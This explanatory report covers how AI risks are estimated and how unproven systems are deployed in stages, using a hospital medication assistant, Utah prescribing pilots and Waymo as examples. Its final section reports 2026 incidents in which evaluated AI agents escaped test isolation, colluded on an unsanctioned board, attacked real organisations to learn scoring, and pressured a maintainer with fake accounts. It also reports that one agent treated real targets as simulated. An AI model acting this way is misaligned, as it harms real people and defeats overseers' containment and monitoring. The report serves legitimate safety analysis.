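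One model covers ransomware attacks in which criminals lock a company's files, steal copies and demand payment. It is limited to companies with revenues of $10 million to $50 million. Even the estimates for attacks without AI were very uncertain, because criminals don't publish their failures and victims often keep quiet. The researchers thought about ten groups carried out this type of attack, but the number could be anywhere from one to 40. Three rough calculations of how many attacks each group attempted gave 150, 350 and 400 a year. The researchers settled on 200, with a range of 75 to 500. Multiplying the number of groups by the attacks per group gives a best guess of 2,000 attempts a year, with a range of 75 to 20,000.

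Of the 43 cybersecurity experts approached about the effect of AI, nine took part. Each had to make about 50 sets of estimates for this model alone. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the size of the damage, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the imagined AI became more capable.

The experts' reasons are at least as useful as their numbers. Some expected AI to bring new criminals into ransomware. Others replied that technical skill was not the main obstacle, since one ransomware network had asked newcomers for a deposit of one bitcoin. The experts also disagreed about whether an AI that was good at hacking would be better at negotiating a ransom. A few answers were odd. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the estimate without AI, and another gave the same figure however capable the AI was.

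Murray and colleagues had human estimates for the ransomware model, but their nine experts could not fill in all nine models. For the other eight, they used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to simulate five experts. When they tested this method on the ransomware model, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but some of their quantities were up to 70% lower. These gaps compound when quantities are multiplied. If three quantities are each 70% too low, their product is about 1/37 of the correct value. Over the whole model, the humans' estimate of the increase in risk could be more than ten times the simulated one.

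In seven of the nine models, the AI available in October 2025 increased the expected damage. In the other two, it appeared to make attackers less dangerous. The researchers suspect that this apparent reduction came partly from their method, because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the original estimates and so left out some of the worst outcomes. The researchers also assumed that attackers could get round every safeguard and that defenders would not adapt, which raises the estimates, but they left out whole types of attack, which lowers the total. The total could therefore be too high or too low, and the researchers sensibly advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

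Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop disagreed about using AI systems to simulate experts. Many wanted to test the idea further because human experts who understand both AI and the field in question are scarce and expensive. But it is circular to ask an AI system how dangerous AI systems are, and the answers may become less trustworthy as the systems get better at recognising when they are being assessed.

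### Forecasts of rarer disasters

Biological attacks offer even less data. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 specialists and 22 generalist forecasters about the risk of a human-caused epidemic, accidental or deliberate, that kills 100,000 people. The median specialist put the risk at 0.3% a year, or 1.5% if language models gained several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. If those rates held for ten years, the total risk would be about 3% and 14%, respectively.

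*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* reaches a similar answer by a different method, combining past cases with expert judgement. It considers an AI that helps an extra 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and to plan an attack. The estimated annual risk of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, which the report equates with 12,000 extra expected deaths a year, or about $100 billion. This implies that an epidemic would kill about 1.4 million people on average. The two studies covered different events and abilities, so their agreement is only rough, but they suggest an annual risk of around one in a hundred rather than one in ten or one in ten thousand.

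Results also depend heavily on how organisers word the question. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study of 272 experts, respondents gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030 if nothing changed. The examples given were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. At the bioterrorism report's exchange rate, $100 billion equals about 12,000 deaths, so the financial threshold is about 80 times lower. Experts could therefore have given the same answer whether they expected a costly wave of cybercrime or a devastating pandemic.

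Such estimates are also hard to combine. If the 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. If they all had the same underlying cause, it could be as low as 10%. Ziosi and colleagues found that AI companies' frameworks usually judge risks one at a time and don't say how to judge the total. It is also unclear whether one unacceptable risk should make a system unacceptable, or whether a company may offset it by reducing another risk, as some older industries allow.

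### Does a number inform people or mislead them?

SaferAI's researchers argue that an explicit estimate is better than a hidden one. A manager who switches the assistant on has accepted some number of harmed patients, even if nobody has written it down. Once the team writes "12% of errors missed", a pharmacist can object to that figure and suggest a way to check it, which is much harder to do with "the risk is low" or an FMEA score of 5. Murray and colleagues hope that publishing their estimates will help experts find exactly where they disagree.

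Critics reply that a risk model includes only the failures its builders thought of. The hospital's table leaves out an attacker who hides instructions in a referral letter, and a day when the assistant stops working and nobody has time to write the lists by hand. Nuclear engineers can identify most of the ways a reactor might fail, but the possible failures of a general-purpose AI are not limited in the same way. Jackson and colleagues' participants suggested that many current risk models in effect give lower bounds on risk, and Murray and colleagues accept that their method cannot cover completely new kinds of attack. The manager may remember the figure of 44 and overlook risks that are not in the table.

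Ziosi and colleagues find problems with estimating both the likelihood and the severity of AI risks. Some of the most serious risks have no relevant history, and researchers have not properly studied how far expert judgement can replace it. Harms such as discrimination are hard to put on any scale. A single score can also hide uncertainty and look more precise than it is. The EU's Code of Practice lets companies express a risk as a score, a grid of likelihood and severity, or a range of probabilities, but gives them little guidance on how to show the uncertainty. The hospital has a simple version of this problem: 44 harms could mean 44 rashes, or 40 rashes and four deaths, so it should at least report deaths separately.

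Adding detail to a risk model may not make it more reliable. Jackson and colleagues' participants doubted that complicated models were worth building from such poor data, because extra steps can make a result look accurate while adding more guesses. Researchers cannot check a model of an unprecedented catastrophe against real cases, but they can check parts of it, for example by running a trial of one step or by changing an input to see whether the conclusion changes. Murray helped to write up the workshop, so its general support for risk modelling is not independent, which makes its criticisms of current models more persuasive.

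In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer agree with the critics that no list of AI dangers can be complete, but they want companies to publish more numbers. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, published the article as the authors' own view. They reviewed frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI issued between 2023 and early 2025, and they compare developing frontier AI to crossing a minefield. In their view, the companies make some attempt to avoid the mines they can detect, and a few are trying to improve their detection, but their plans barely allow for the mines they cannot detect.

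The article's most convincing example is about testing. When a model fails to do something dangerous in a test, the result is only a lower limit on its abilities, because a better prompt or further training might reveal more. The frameworks mostly treat it as an upper limit. None of them includes an estimate of how often a test would miss a dangerous ability, or a statement of how much risk the company will accept once its safeguards are in place. Anthropic also wrote in its framework that it did not yet understand highly persuasive AI well enough to include it in its commitments. Collman and colleagues argue that poor understanding of a risk is no reason to leave it out, though they would have accepted an argument that the risk was below a stated percentage.

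They anticipate the objection that outsiders would call the companies' numbers wrong. They answer that this is largely the purpose of publishing them, because people can then argue about the numbers and improve them. They note that NASA often publishes its estimates of catastrophic failure, and say that even a guess is better than silence as long as the company updates it.

The companies' documents contain a partial reply to Collman and colleagues. In its framework, OpenAI promised to keep searching for unknown kinds of catastrophe, and Anthropic at least admitted the gap on persuasion. Collman and colleagues answer that a company needs protection against a danger before finding it. A stronger reply is that a percentage for unknown dangers would have almost no evidence behind it, and a company under commercial pressure could choose a figure that suited it. Collman and colleagues expect that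 pressure, so they want auditors and regulators to be able to challenge the figures. But their own belief that disaster is very likely is also a judgement, and they do not derive a number for it in their article. The frameworks have changed since the article, and Anthropic now publishes risk reports, at least one of which METR has reviewed.

For ordinary systems, a team can estimate how many hazards its list leaves out. The hospital could ask two groups to look for hazards separately. If one finds 20, the other finds 15 and ten are on both lists, the second group has found half of the first group's hazards. It has probably found about half of all the hazards too, which suggests a total of 30. The groups have found 25 between them, so about five are missing. The true number is probably higher, because both groups will tend to overlook the same things. Once the assistant is running, the hospital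 can also count errors of kinds that nobody listed. If these make up ten of the first 40 errors, the list covers only about three quarters of errors. The critics' case is strongest for catastrophes that have never happened, because neither method works for them.

### Ranges, worst cases and precaution

A wide range is good enough if the decision would be the same at both ends. Suppose an audit shows that lists written by clinicians contain about 500 errors a year that nobody catches. The hospital tests the assistant on 3,000 old records and finds 30 errors, so the true error rate is probably between 0.7% and 1.4%. At the 8% to 17% miss rate estimated from the planted errors, about 100 to 450 of the assistant's errors would get past clinicians each year, which is fewer than 500 even at the high end. The hospital doesn't need to know how often a missed error harms a patient, provided that the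 assistant's errors are no more dangerous than the clinicians'.

Ranges are also enough to choose between safeguards. A change that halves the miss rate halves the number of harmed patients, whether that number is 5 or 660. Jackson and colleagues suggest building several models with different assumptions, as climate scientists do, and looking for shared conclusions. Two models' estimates of the total damage may differ tenfold, yet both may show that the same safeguard would prevent the most.

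The worst case is a better guide to whether a system stays within a limit. If the hospital has decided to accept no more than 50 harms a year, it cannot conclude from a central estimate of 44 that the assistant meets the limit, because the true figure could be far higher. The hospital should compare the limit with the top of its range and leave a margin for anything missing from its risk model. The EU's Code requires such a margin, which has to allow for a model that becomes more capable after the assessment, tests that understate what the model can do, and safeguards that fail. Ziosi and colleagues report that companies often omit this margin.

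Precaution means ruling out an outcome, or avoiding the activity that could cause it, without waiting for a probability estimate. It makes sense when the harm would be irreversible and nobody can defend an upper limit on its probability. Touzet and colleagues found that nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines all combine probabilities for most risks with firm guarantees against outcomes considered unacceptable. The hospital can use its dose-checking program to provide such a guarantee. If the program blocks every dose above the permitted maximum, the hospital does not have to estimate how often the assistant would suggest one.

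Such guarantees are much harder to give for frontier AI, because nobody can yet prove what a large model will or won't do. Touzet and colleagues therefore want more research into AI that can be proven safe. Until such AI exists, a developer that can't put an upper limit on the chance of a catastrophe has to restrict what the model can reach, or not build it.

Precaution also has drawbacks. If the hospital waited for a reliable estimate of the probability of harm before using the assistant, clinicians would keep writing the lists themselves, and about 500 errors a year would still get through.

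## How can an unproven system be put into use cautiously?

The hospital eventually has to decide whether to switch the assistant on, which creates a circular problem. Koopman and Wagner (2020) describe this problem for self-driving cars in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*. Only large-scale use can settle how safe a new car is, but nobody can justify large-scale use with high confidence until they know how safe it is. The usual solution is to start with use so limited that a mistake would do little harm, and to expand it only if the results support doing so.

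### Limiting where the system works

An operational design domain is the set of conditions that a system's designers built it for and assessed it in. The idea comes from self-driving cars, where good results on highways in clear weather do not show that a car can handle city streets or snow. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which is about railways, gives the example of a model that looks for faulty welds in photographs. Experts set limits on the image's brightness and allowed the part to be rotated up to 30 degrees either way and shifted up to 5 millimetres. A person can inspect any weld whose photograph falls outside those limits.

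The hospital might restrict its assistant to adults whose records contain a current body weight and a recent kidney test, and exclude cancer drugs. Suppose 500 lists a day meet these conditions. Clinicians write the other lists themselves. The restriction works only if the hospital has identified the conditions that matter and somebody notices when a patient falls outside them.

Utah found a gap of this kind in January 2026, when it let an AI from the company Doctronic renew prescriptions that a licensed clinician had already issued. The AI's domain was limited to about 190 common drugs, excluding controlled substances, injections and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. The AI could see which prescriptions a patient had collected, but not necessarily their recent test results or hospital stays. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy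 concedes that such information matters most in long-term illness, which is what the pilot treats, but adds that pharmacists and online doctors often renew prescriptions without a full record.

The office proposed removing flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, from the list. For blood thinners, it wanted screening questions before each renewal and regular physician visits. Clinical experts had reviewed the list before launch and left these drugs on it. Doctronic's own evidence also came from a different domain. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that the company had compared its AI with clinicians in urgent-care cases, and that the AI matched their treatment plan 99% of the time.

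### Can a general assistant have a boundary?

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, proposes design domains for general-purpose AI. Like Bloomfield and Rushby, Khlaaf wants each intended use assessed separately, and each would have its own domain. Every domain covers the application, the people involved, the part of the system through which harm could arise, characteristics such as race or disability, and the assets at stake. Assessors then check the combinations of these elements for hazards. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* likewise argues that all AI applications would benefit from the requirements that car developers already follow.

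Limiting a system's tasks is difficult when the system is a general assistant, because it has no natural boundary and a tight limit removes the reason for buying it. It is also hard to detect when a request falls outside the limit. Software can measure the brightness of a photograph, but it cannot easily tell whether a question about doses comes from a nurse, a worried parent or a novelist.

Khlaaf's method therefore suits the hospital much better than it suits the model's developer. The developer of an open-ended assistant could limit what the system can do instead of what people may ask. It might let the assistant read a calendar but not send emails, or cap its spending at €20. Ordinary software can enforce such limits whatever the conversation is about, though they don't prevent harmful advice.

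### Running beside existing practice

In a parallel run, the assistant drafts every list but nobody acts on the drafts. Clinicians write their own lists as before, without seeing the assistant's. A program compares the two, and a pharmacist reviews the differences. Over 60 days the hospital collects 30,000 pairs. If 2% differ, the pharmacist has 600 pairs to review, which takes 50 hours at five minutes each.

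The central estimates in the hospital's event tree imply that 30,000 drafts would contain about 60 errors serious enough to harm a patient if a clinician missed them. If staff found anything close to that many, the hospital would send the assistant back to its supplier. Finding none would be surprisingly good, so staff should plant some errors to check that the comparison catches them. If it catches the planted errors and finds no real ones, the hospital can use the zero-failure formula to claim a rate of no more than about one harmful error in 10,000 lists.

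The comparison misses any mistake that the clinician and the assistant both make. It also doesn't show how clinicians will behave once they can see the drafts. Because nobody acts on the drafts, the pharmacist has to judge what would have happened if someone had followed a wrong one. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes a similar difficulty with cars. A safe outcome after a car brakes does not prove that it needed to brake, so engineers have to reconstruct what would have happened if the car had not braked.

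### Releasing in stages, with rules set in advance

The hospital now starts using the system for 5,000 lists. If the true rate of harmful errors is as high as one in 10,000 lists, the hospital should expect 0.5 harmful errors in the drafts. Clinicians missed 12% of the errors that staff planted earlier, so they would miss about 0.06 of these harmful errors.

A stage with no harmful errors would add little more evidence about the drafts, because even if the assistant makes a harmful error in one list in 10,000, it has a 61% chance of getting through 5,000 lists without one. The stage is mainly a test of whether clinicians keep checking properly. Staff could plant another 200 errors, with a pharmacist ready to remove any that a clinician signs. The managers should write down beforehand what each result will mean, since people who have paid for a system can usually find a reason to excuse a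 bad result.

| Result of the 5,000-list stage | Decision |
|---|---|
| No harmful error in the drafts, and clinicians miss at most 34 of the 200 planted errors | Go on to 5,800 lists |
| No harmful error, but clinicians miss 35 or more | Change the screen or the staffing, then repeat the stage at the same size |
| A clinician catches a harmful error | Go back to the parallel run until the record again supports one in 10,000 |
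| A harmful error reaches a patient | Switch the assistant off, investigate, and reconsider the whole release |

The limit of 34 is 17%, the top of the range from the earlier test. The next stage can have 5,800 lists because 35,000 clean lists support a slightly lower rate of harmful errors, and at that rate the expected number in 5,800 lists is again 0.5. Under this rule, each stage increases the total number of lists by a sixth, so the hospital would need 15 clean stages to reach 300,000.

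Suppose instead that a clinician catches a harmful error on the 2,000th live list. The record now has one error in 32,000 lists, which is only enough to support a limit of about one harmful error in 6,750 lists. To support a limit of one in 10,000 again, the hospital needs 15,400 more lists without an error, for a total of 47,400.

The hospital could also fix the fault and start counting from zero. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) cites work by Littlewood and Wright from 1997 showing that it is more cautious to keep the failure in the record and assume that the repair changed nothing. Under the hospital's formula, which option requires more lists depends on when the error occurs. After an error on list 1,000 of the parallel run, keeping it in the record requires 46,400 more lists, while a fresh start requires 30,000. For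 the error on the 2,000th live list, the fresh start requires more. The plan could require whichever option takes more lists.

Rules this strict will often stop an acceptable system. An assistant that exactly meets the target of one in 10,000 has a 39% chance of failing the first live stage. The hospital should accept those odds only if it can tolerate the delay. Otherwise, it will be tempted to drop the rule the first time an assistant fails.

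### How far ahead a clean record reaches

*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) uses conservative Bayesian inference to calculate how large the next stage can be. An assessor needs to supply only a statement or two that they can defend, and the calculation gives the least favourable result across every set of beliefs that fits those statements. Ordinary Bayesian inference requires a probability for every possible failure rate, which hardly anyone can justify.

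Suppose the hospital's managers are 50% sure that the assistant makes practically no harmful errors within its domain. They have no idea how bad it is if they are wrong. After 30,000 clean lists, the least favourable possibility is a rate of about one in 26,000, which is low enough to stay hidden so far but high enough to cause trouble soon. The calculation then runs as follows:

1. An assistant with that rate had a 31% chance of producing 30,000 clean lists. One with no harmful errors was certain to.
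2. The managers began at 50:50, so the probability that they have the faulty kind is now 0.31 / 1.31, or 24%.
3. The faulty kind has a 21% chance of at least one harmful error in the next 6,000 lists.
4. The overall chance of a harmful error in those lists is 24% of 21%, or 5%.

The managers can therefore be at least 95% confident in the next 6,000 lists, and the planned stage of 5,000 fits. Bishop and colleagues call this reach the confidence horizon. It depends heavily on the belief that the managers started with:

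| Belief beforehand that the system is practically free of harmful faults | Horizon at 95% confidence, as a multiple of the clean record | After 30,000 clean lists |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 0.04 | 1,200 lists |
| 50% | 0.2 | 6,000 lists |
| 82% | 1 | 30,000 lists |
| 92% | 5 | 150,000 lists |
| 95% | 100 | 3 million lists |

In the last row, nearly all the confidence comes from the starting belief, as Littlewood and Strigini warned. The method is most useful for short steps, where a modest belief and a modest record together support a conclusion that neither could alone.

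Like the zero-failure formula, the method mainly assumes that neither the system nor the way people use it changes for the worse. A single harmful error also invalidates the argument. Bishop and colleagues think the method suits simple machines in closed places, such as a self-driving truck in a mine, for their whole working lives, but suits ordinary self-driving cars only in their early operation. Given the predictions from its own event tree, the hospital would struggle to defend 50% confidence that the language model is nearly faultless, but its dose-checking program is simple enough to justify that confidence.

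Growth uses up the horizon quickly. One hospital takes 12 days to produce 6,000 lists. If the supplier switched on a hundred hospitals of the same size at once, they would take under three hours. Bishop and colleagues give an example with cars that starts from a 92% belief. One clean year then supports confidence in the next five years if the fleet stays the same size, but in less than a year and a half if it grows steadily from nothing.

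Cautious assumptions do not guarantee a cautious answer. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako, Strigini and colleagues, 2020) shows that the least favourable beliefs for one question can be optimistic for another. The hospital therefore needs separate calculations for whether the rate is below one in 10,000 and whether the next 6,000 lists will be clean. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) shows that treating tests as independent can produce the most optimistic conclusion that the assessor's beliefs allow. This matters for the hospital because some patients stay five days, and lists for the same patient may not be independent.

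### Staged releases in Utah and on the road

Doctronic's pilot has three stages. According to Healthesystems, physicians review the first 250 patients' renewals before they reach a pharmacy, review the next 1,000 patients' renewals afterwards, and then check 5–10% each month. Fortune (2026) describes the first stage as 250 renewals for each category of medicine, which could mean many times more checking. A staged release should make clear how much checking each stage requires.

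About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic rated the risk from disagreements between its AI and the physicians as minor to moderate at most. Outside testers found possible weaknesses under hostile use, but the office judged harm to typical users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of any benefit.

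Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed 91% of the time. The figure was 97% when it included cases where a second physician approved after the first had asked for more information. Where the AI declined to renew, physicians called 31% of its clinical referrals overly cautious. The sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, though the state has started an independent review. The pilot was still in its first stage after seven months.

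The Utah Department of Commerce set explicit thresholds for another company, Legion Health. Legion's AI must reach more than 98% agreement with physicians on the first 250 requests, which they review beforehand, and more than 99% on the next 1,000, which they review afterwards. Neither of the figures for Doctronic's system would have met the first threshold.

The thresholds are clear, but the samples are small. Legion would pass if physicians disagreed with four of the first 250 decisions, although the true rate of disagreement could be about 3.6%. Even if none of 1,250 requests led to serious harm, the true rate of such harm could still be as high as about one in 400. Agreement is also a weak measure of safety when the physician and the AI are both missing the same test result.

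The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the Doctronic agreement only afterward, and called for the pilot's suspension. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that the pilot was a controlled test in which a physician still reviewed every renewal. This reply addresses the immediate danger well but is a weaker defense of the pilot's design. Members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards later raised the concerns that led the office to propose removing flecainide, and the state could have consulted them first.

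In October Utah widened the experiment before Doctronic's 12-month agreement had ended. An AI from Nolla Health may write first prescriptions for acne, with three stages of physician review (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). The new pilots also include physical therapy after childbirth (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). Acne is a sensible first step beyond renewals, but writing a first prescription is a different task, so the renewal record offers little evidence of how well an AI will do it.

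Waymo has expanded its driverless taxis city by city. Liu, Boyd and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, count ten American cities where the service was open to the public by early 2026, with London planned. Each new city changes the operational design domain, the conditions in which the system is designed to drive. The company's crash figures cover five urban areas, so it relies on evidence from elsewhere for some of the newer cities and will rely on it more for London, where cars drive on the left.

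At its recent pace, Waymo adds less than a fifth to its record each quarter, much as the hospital does with each stage. Bishop and colleagues' formula no longer applies to Waymo because its cars have had crashes. With so many miles driven, ordinary crash statistics work better.

### Layers of defence, monitoring and rollback

Self-driving cars often have a separate safety monitor. Salako and Muhammad describe a three-part design in which one part proposes a manoeuvre, a checker allows or rejects it, and a simple fallback brings the car to a state of minimal risk. At the hospital, the assistant proposes a list, the dose-checking program allows or rejects it, and the fallback is a clinician who writes the list from scratch.

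Bloomfield and Rushby recommend such guards where checking an answer is easier than producing it. A nuclear plant's protection system, for example, needs only a few readings of temperature, pressure and flow, not a detailed model of the core. In 2024 they found no mention of these designs in the AI safety frameworks they examined, which relied on weaker tests and on adjusting the model itself.

Layers help only if they fail at different times. Bishop and colleagues point out that a guard's performance also depends on the system it guards, so the hospital would have to retest its program after every model update. If the program stopped 5% of correct lists, clinicians would get 25 false alarms a day and soon learn to dismiss them.

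The hospital's logs should therefore separate false alarms from missed errors. Four mistakes in 50,000 checks are a nuisance if they are all false alarms, but could mean four deaths if they are all missed overdoses. Salako and Muhammad show that logs without this detail can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to be cautious.

Monitoring limits harm by shortening the time between a fault and its discovery. Suppose an update puts a wrong unit in one list in 100, or five lists a day. Staff will have five lists to correct if they notice within a day, but 35 if they notice after a week. The hospital can then roll back to the previous model or have clinicians write the lists themselves. It needs to decide in advance who may switch the assistant off, including overnight, and who will trace the patients on the affected lists.

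This plan fails if the ward cannot return to its earlier way of working. The supplier may have deleted the old version, managers may have cut the staff who used to write the lists, or clinicians may be out of practice. Working without the assistant one day a month would show whether the ward can still manage.

### A safety case that states what would overturn it

The hospital can gather its evidence in a safety case, as Waymo does. The hospital would argue that the assistant should be allowed to draft lists for certain adults while clinicians check them, and cite the parallel run, the planted errors and the tests of the dose-checking program.

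Bloomfield and Rushby warn that complacency and confirmation bias are the main dangers in writing one. Their remedy is to include defeaters, which are explicit doubts about any part of the argument. The writers must refute each one or accept it openly as a remaining risk. The hospital could also list events that would suspend its approval:

- The supplier changes the model.
- Clinicians miss more than 34 of 200 planted errors.
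- The typical time spent checking a list falls from two minutes to less than one.
- A harmful error occurs that the hazard analysis did not predict.

The case should also allow for the possibility that its main claim is false. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, show that this possibility dominates the risk in early use. Suppose the supplier claims one harmful error per million lists. The managers are 90% sure of this, and think the rate could be as high as one in 1,000 if the claim is wrong. The risk for the next list is then at most:

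0.9 × 1/1,000,000 + 0.1 × 1/1,000 ≈ 1/10,000

This is about a hundred times worse than the supplier's figure. If the supplier claimed one error per billion lists, the estimated risk would barely change. If the managers became 99% sure of the original claim, the risk would fall about ninefold. Strigini (2025) suggests adding backup claims. If separate evidence about the dose-checking program showed that the error rate could not exceed one in 10,000 even if the supplier's claim were wrong, the risk would fall by about the same amount.

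A safety case, like a hazard analysis, covers only what somebody thought of, so the hospital could have the opposing case written by a pharmacist who had no part in buying the assistant.

### When early failures are large, hidden or permanent

All these measures depend on early failures being small, visible and reversible. The hospital mostly meets these conditions, because one wrong list affects one patient, several people could notice it, and the ward can go back to its old practice the same day, although it cannot undo a death.

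Other systems cannot be introduced in small stages. Bishop and colleagues mention the first version of the Ariane 5 rocket's control system, which was certain to destroy the rocket. Even a single launch would expose the whole rocket to the fault. An AI agent with access to a power grid poses the same problem, because its first serious mistake could be as large as any later one. Using the agent less often makes such a mistake less likely but does not reduce the damage it would do.

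Harm can also stay hidden until a release is complete. Bloomfield and Rushby mention loss of trust in institutions and long-term changes in how people think, neither of which would show up in a 60-day trial. A system may also behave well with little access and differently with more, in which case the early stages would not reveal how it behaves after full release. Some losses are permanent even if someone notices them immediately, such as the leak of a secret or the publication of a model's weights, since the developer cannot recall the copies.

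When a single failure could do great damage, it makes more sense to increase a system's access in stages than to increase how often people use it in stages. An agent could start with a copy of the grid's data, then give advice that an engineer carries out, and later control one piece of equipment that the engineer can override. At each stage, the developer and the grid's operator would have to show that they could bear both the worst possible failure and the expected number of failures. If even the lowest useful level of access could cause large-scale, irreversible harm, no first stage is safe, and the evidence has to come from sources other than use.

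## What happened when AI developers' frameworks met real incidents?

Nearly every framework for frontier AI includes testing models for dangerous capabilities before release. In 2026, some of those tests caused incidents when AI agents attacked real organisations instead of practice targets.

Evaluators measure an AI agent's hacking skill by giving it a task in a simulated network, such as retrieving protected data. They normally switch off the safeguards that make a released model refuse such work, to find out what the model could do without them. Safety then depends on keeping the agent inside the simulation and noticing quickly if it gets out.

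### The incidents of 2026

In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 of them had joined the attack. The attack seemed mainly aimed at learning how OpenAI was scoring the evaluation.

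OpenAI already knew about this kind of hazard. It had taken part, with Anthropic, Google and Meta, in the pilot study behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the risk from misaligned agents (those that act against their developer's intentions) inside AI companies. The isolation failed in July, and the number of agents involved suggests that monitoring was also missing or too slow. Cerrudo (2026) reports in *OpenAI AI Agent Bypasses Internet Restrictions* that by late September another agent had got round OpenAI's internet restrictions by an unintended route, and that the company paused tool-using work with its most capable models.

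Anthropic's incidents had a more ordinary cause, a misconfiguration that connected its models to the internet during testing. The models were working in test environments built by an outside partner, and their instructions said they were in a simulation without internet access. They gained unauthorised access to real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four such cases.

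Anthropic disclosed the first three incidents on 30 July. They involved six of the 141,006 test runs it had reviewed, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic admits Claude isn't "perfectly aligned" after AI models went rogue* (2026). A random sample of 5,000 of those transcripts would have had about an 80% chance of including none of the six. Anthropic used an AI agent to search them, but the search missed a set of transcripts, including those from a fourth incident in January. The company found that incident in August, while gathering material for METR. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

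In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blames a failure of operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It had described both faults in earlier system cards, the documents it publishes with its models, but nobody had checked that the test environment matched its description. Trying to open a web page from inside the environment would probably have exposed the problem.

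Anthropic also raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low, and its *System Card* (2026) for its September models cites the incidents as the reason. Risk assessments should change in response to such incidents, but the new rating doesn't make the next test safer.

The third organisation was AISI, the British institute that tests other developers' models. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems. AISI's *Incident Report* says the institute had run one hacking challenge 122 times with several models, and in ten of those runs an agent had acted against real people and organisations. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

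This time AISI had given the agents internet access deliberately, as it usually did in such tests, rather than through a misconfiguration. Nine of the ten runs with misbehavior involved Claude Mythos 5, which had attempted the challenge 43 times, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). That is 21% of its runs, compared with one run in 79 for all the other models together. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) names models from both Anthropic and OpenAI, so the tenth run was presumably an OpenAI model's. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept it. AISI says no real-world harm resulted.

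AISI probably understood the hazard as well as anyone. In March it had published a test of whether agents can break out of closed environments, and in April it described an agent that had worked out from inside such an environment which organisation was running it. A week before the incident, it reported cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking skill. Evidently, this research had not led it to limit internet access in the July test.

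### How AISI revised its tests

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and promised three changes before it would resume them. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, reports that it has made all three:

| Before the incident | Change |
|---|---|
| Agents had open internet access, like a real attacker | Tighter controls on internet access |
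| Staff discovered the problem from data leaving the system | Monitoring of evaluations while they run |
| The test's design allowed an agent to pursue its task outside the simulation | A reassessment of how AISI designs evaluations and their environments |

Staff from several teams worked on the changes, with help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. AISI resumed most of its evaluations about nine weeks after the incident and described the work so far as a first phase. AISI's response is a good example of the recursive practice Downer found in aviation, because it investigated a failure, changed the design and published an account that others can copy.

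AISI had allowed internet access because a real attacker would have it, so testing under the tighter controls may make an agent look less capable than it is. Evaluators can partly compensate by building better simulated services, but this takes time. AISI also wrote the account of its own repairs, and a few weeks without an incident could not show that they work.

In a later post, AISI (2026) adds that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected, a principle that people in older industries would recognise. The hospital's dose-checking program follows the same principle. The hospital could also apply it to the parallel run by confirming for itself that the assistant cannot write to patients' live records during the trial.

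AISI had another reason not to rely on the model's behaviour. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the July test as a simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar but weaker results in other companies' models.

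This makes monitoring harder, because a person or program reading the model's reasoning may accept a bad excuse. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat harmful actions as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning appears to treat the situation as unreal.

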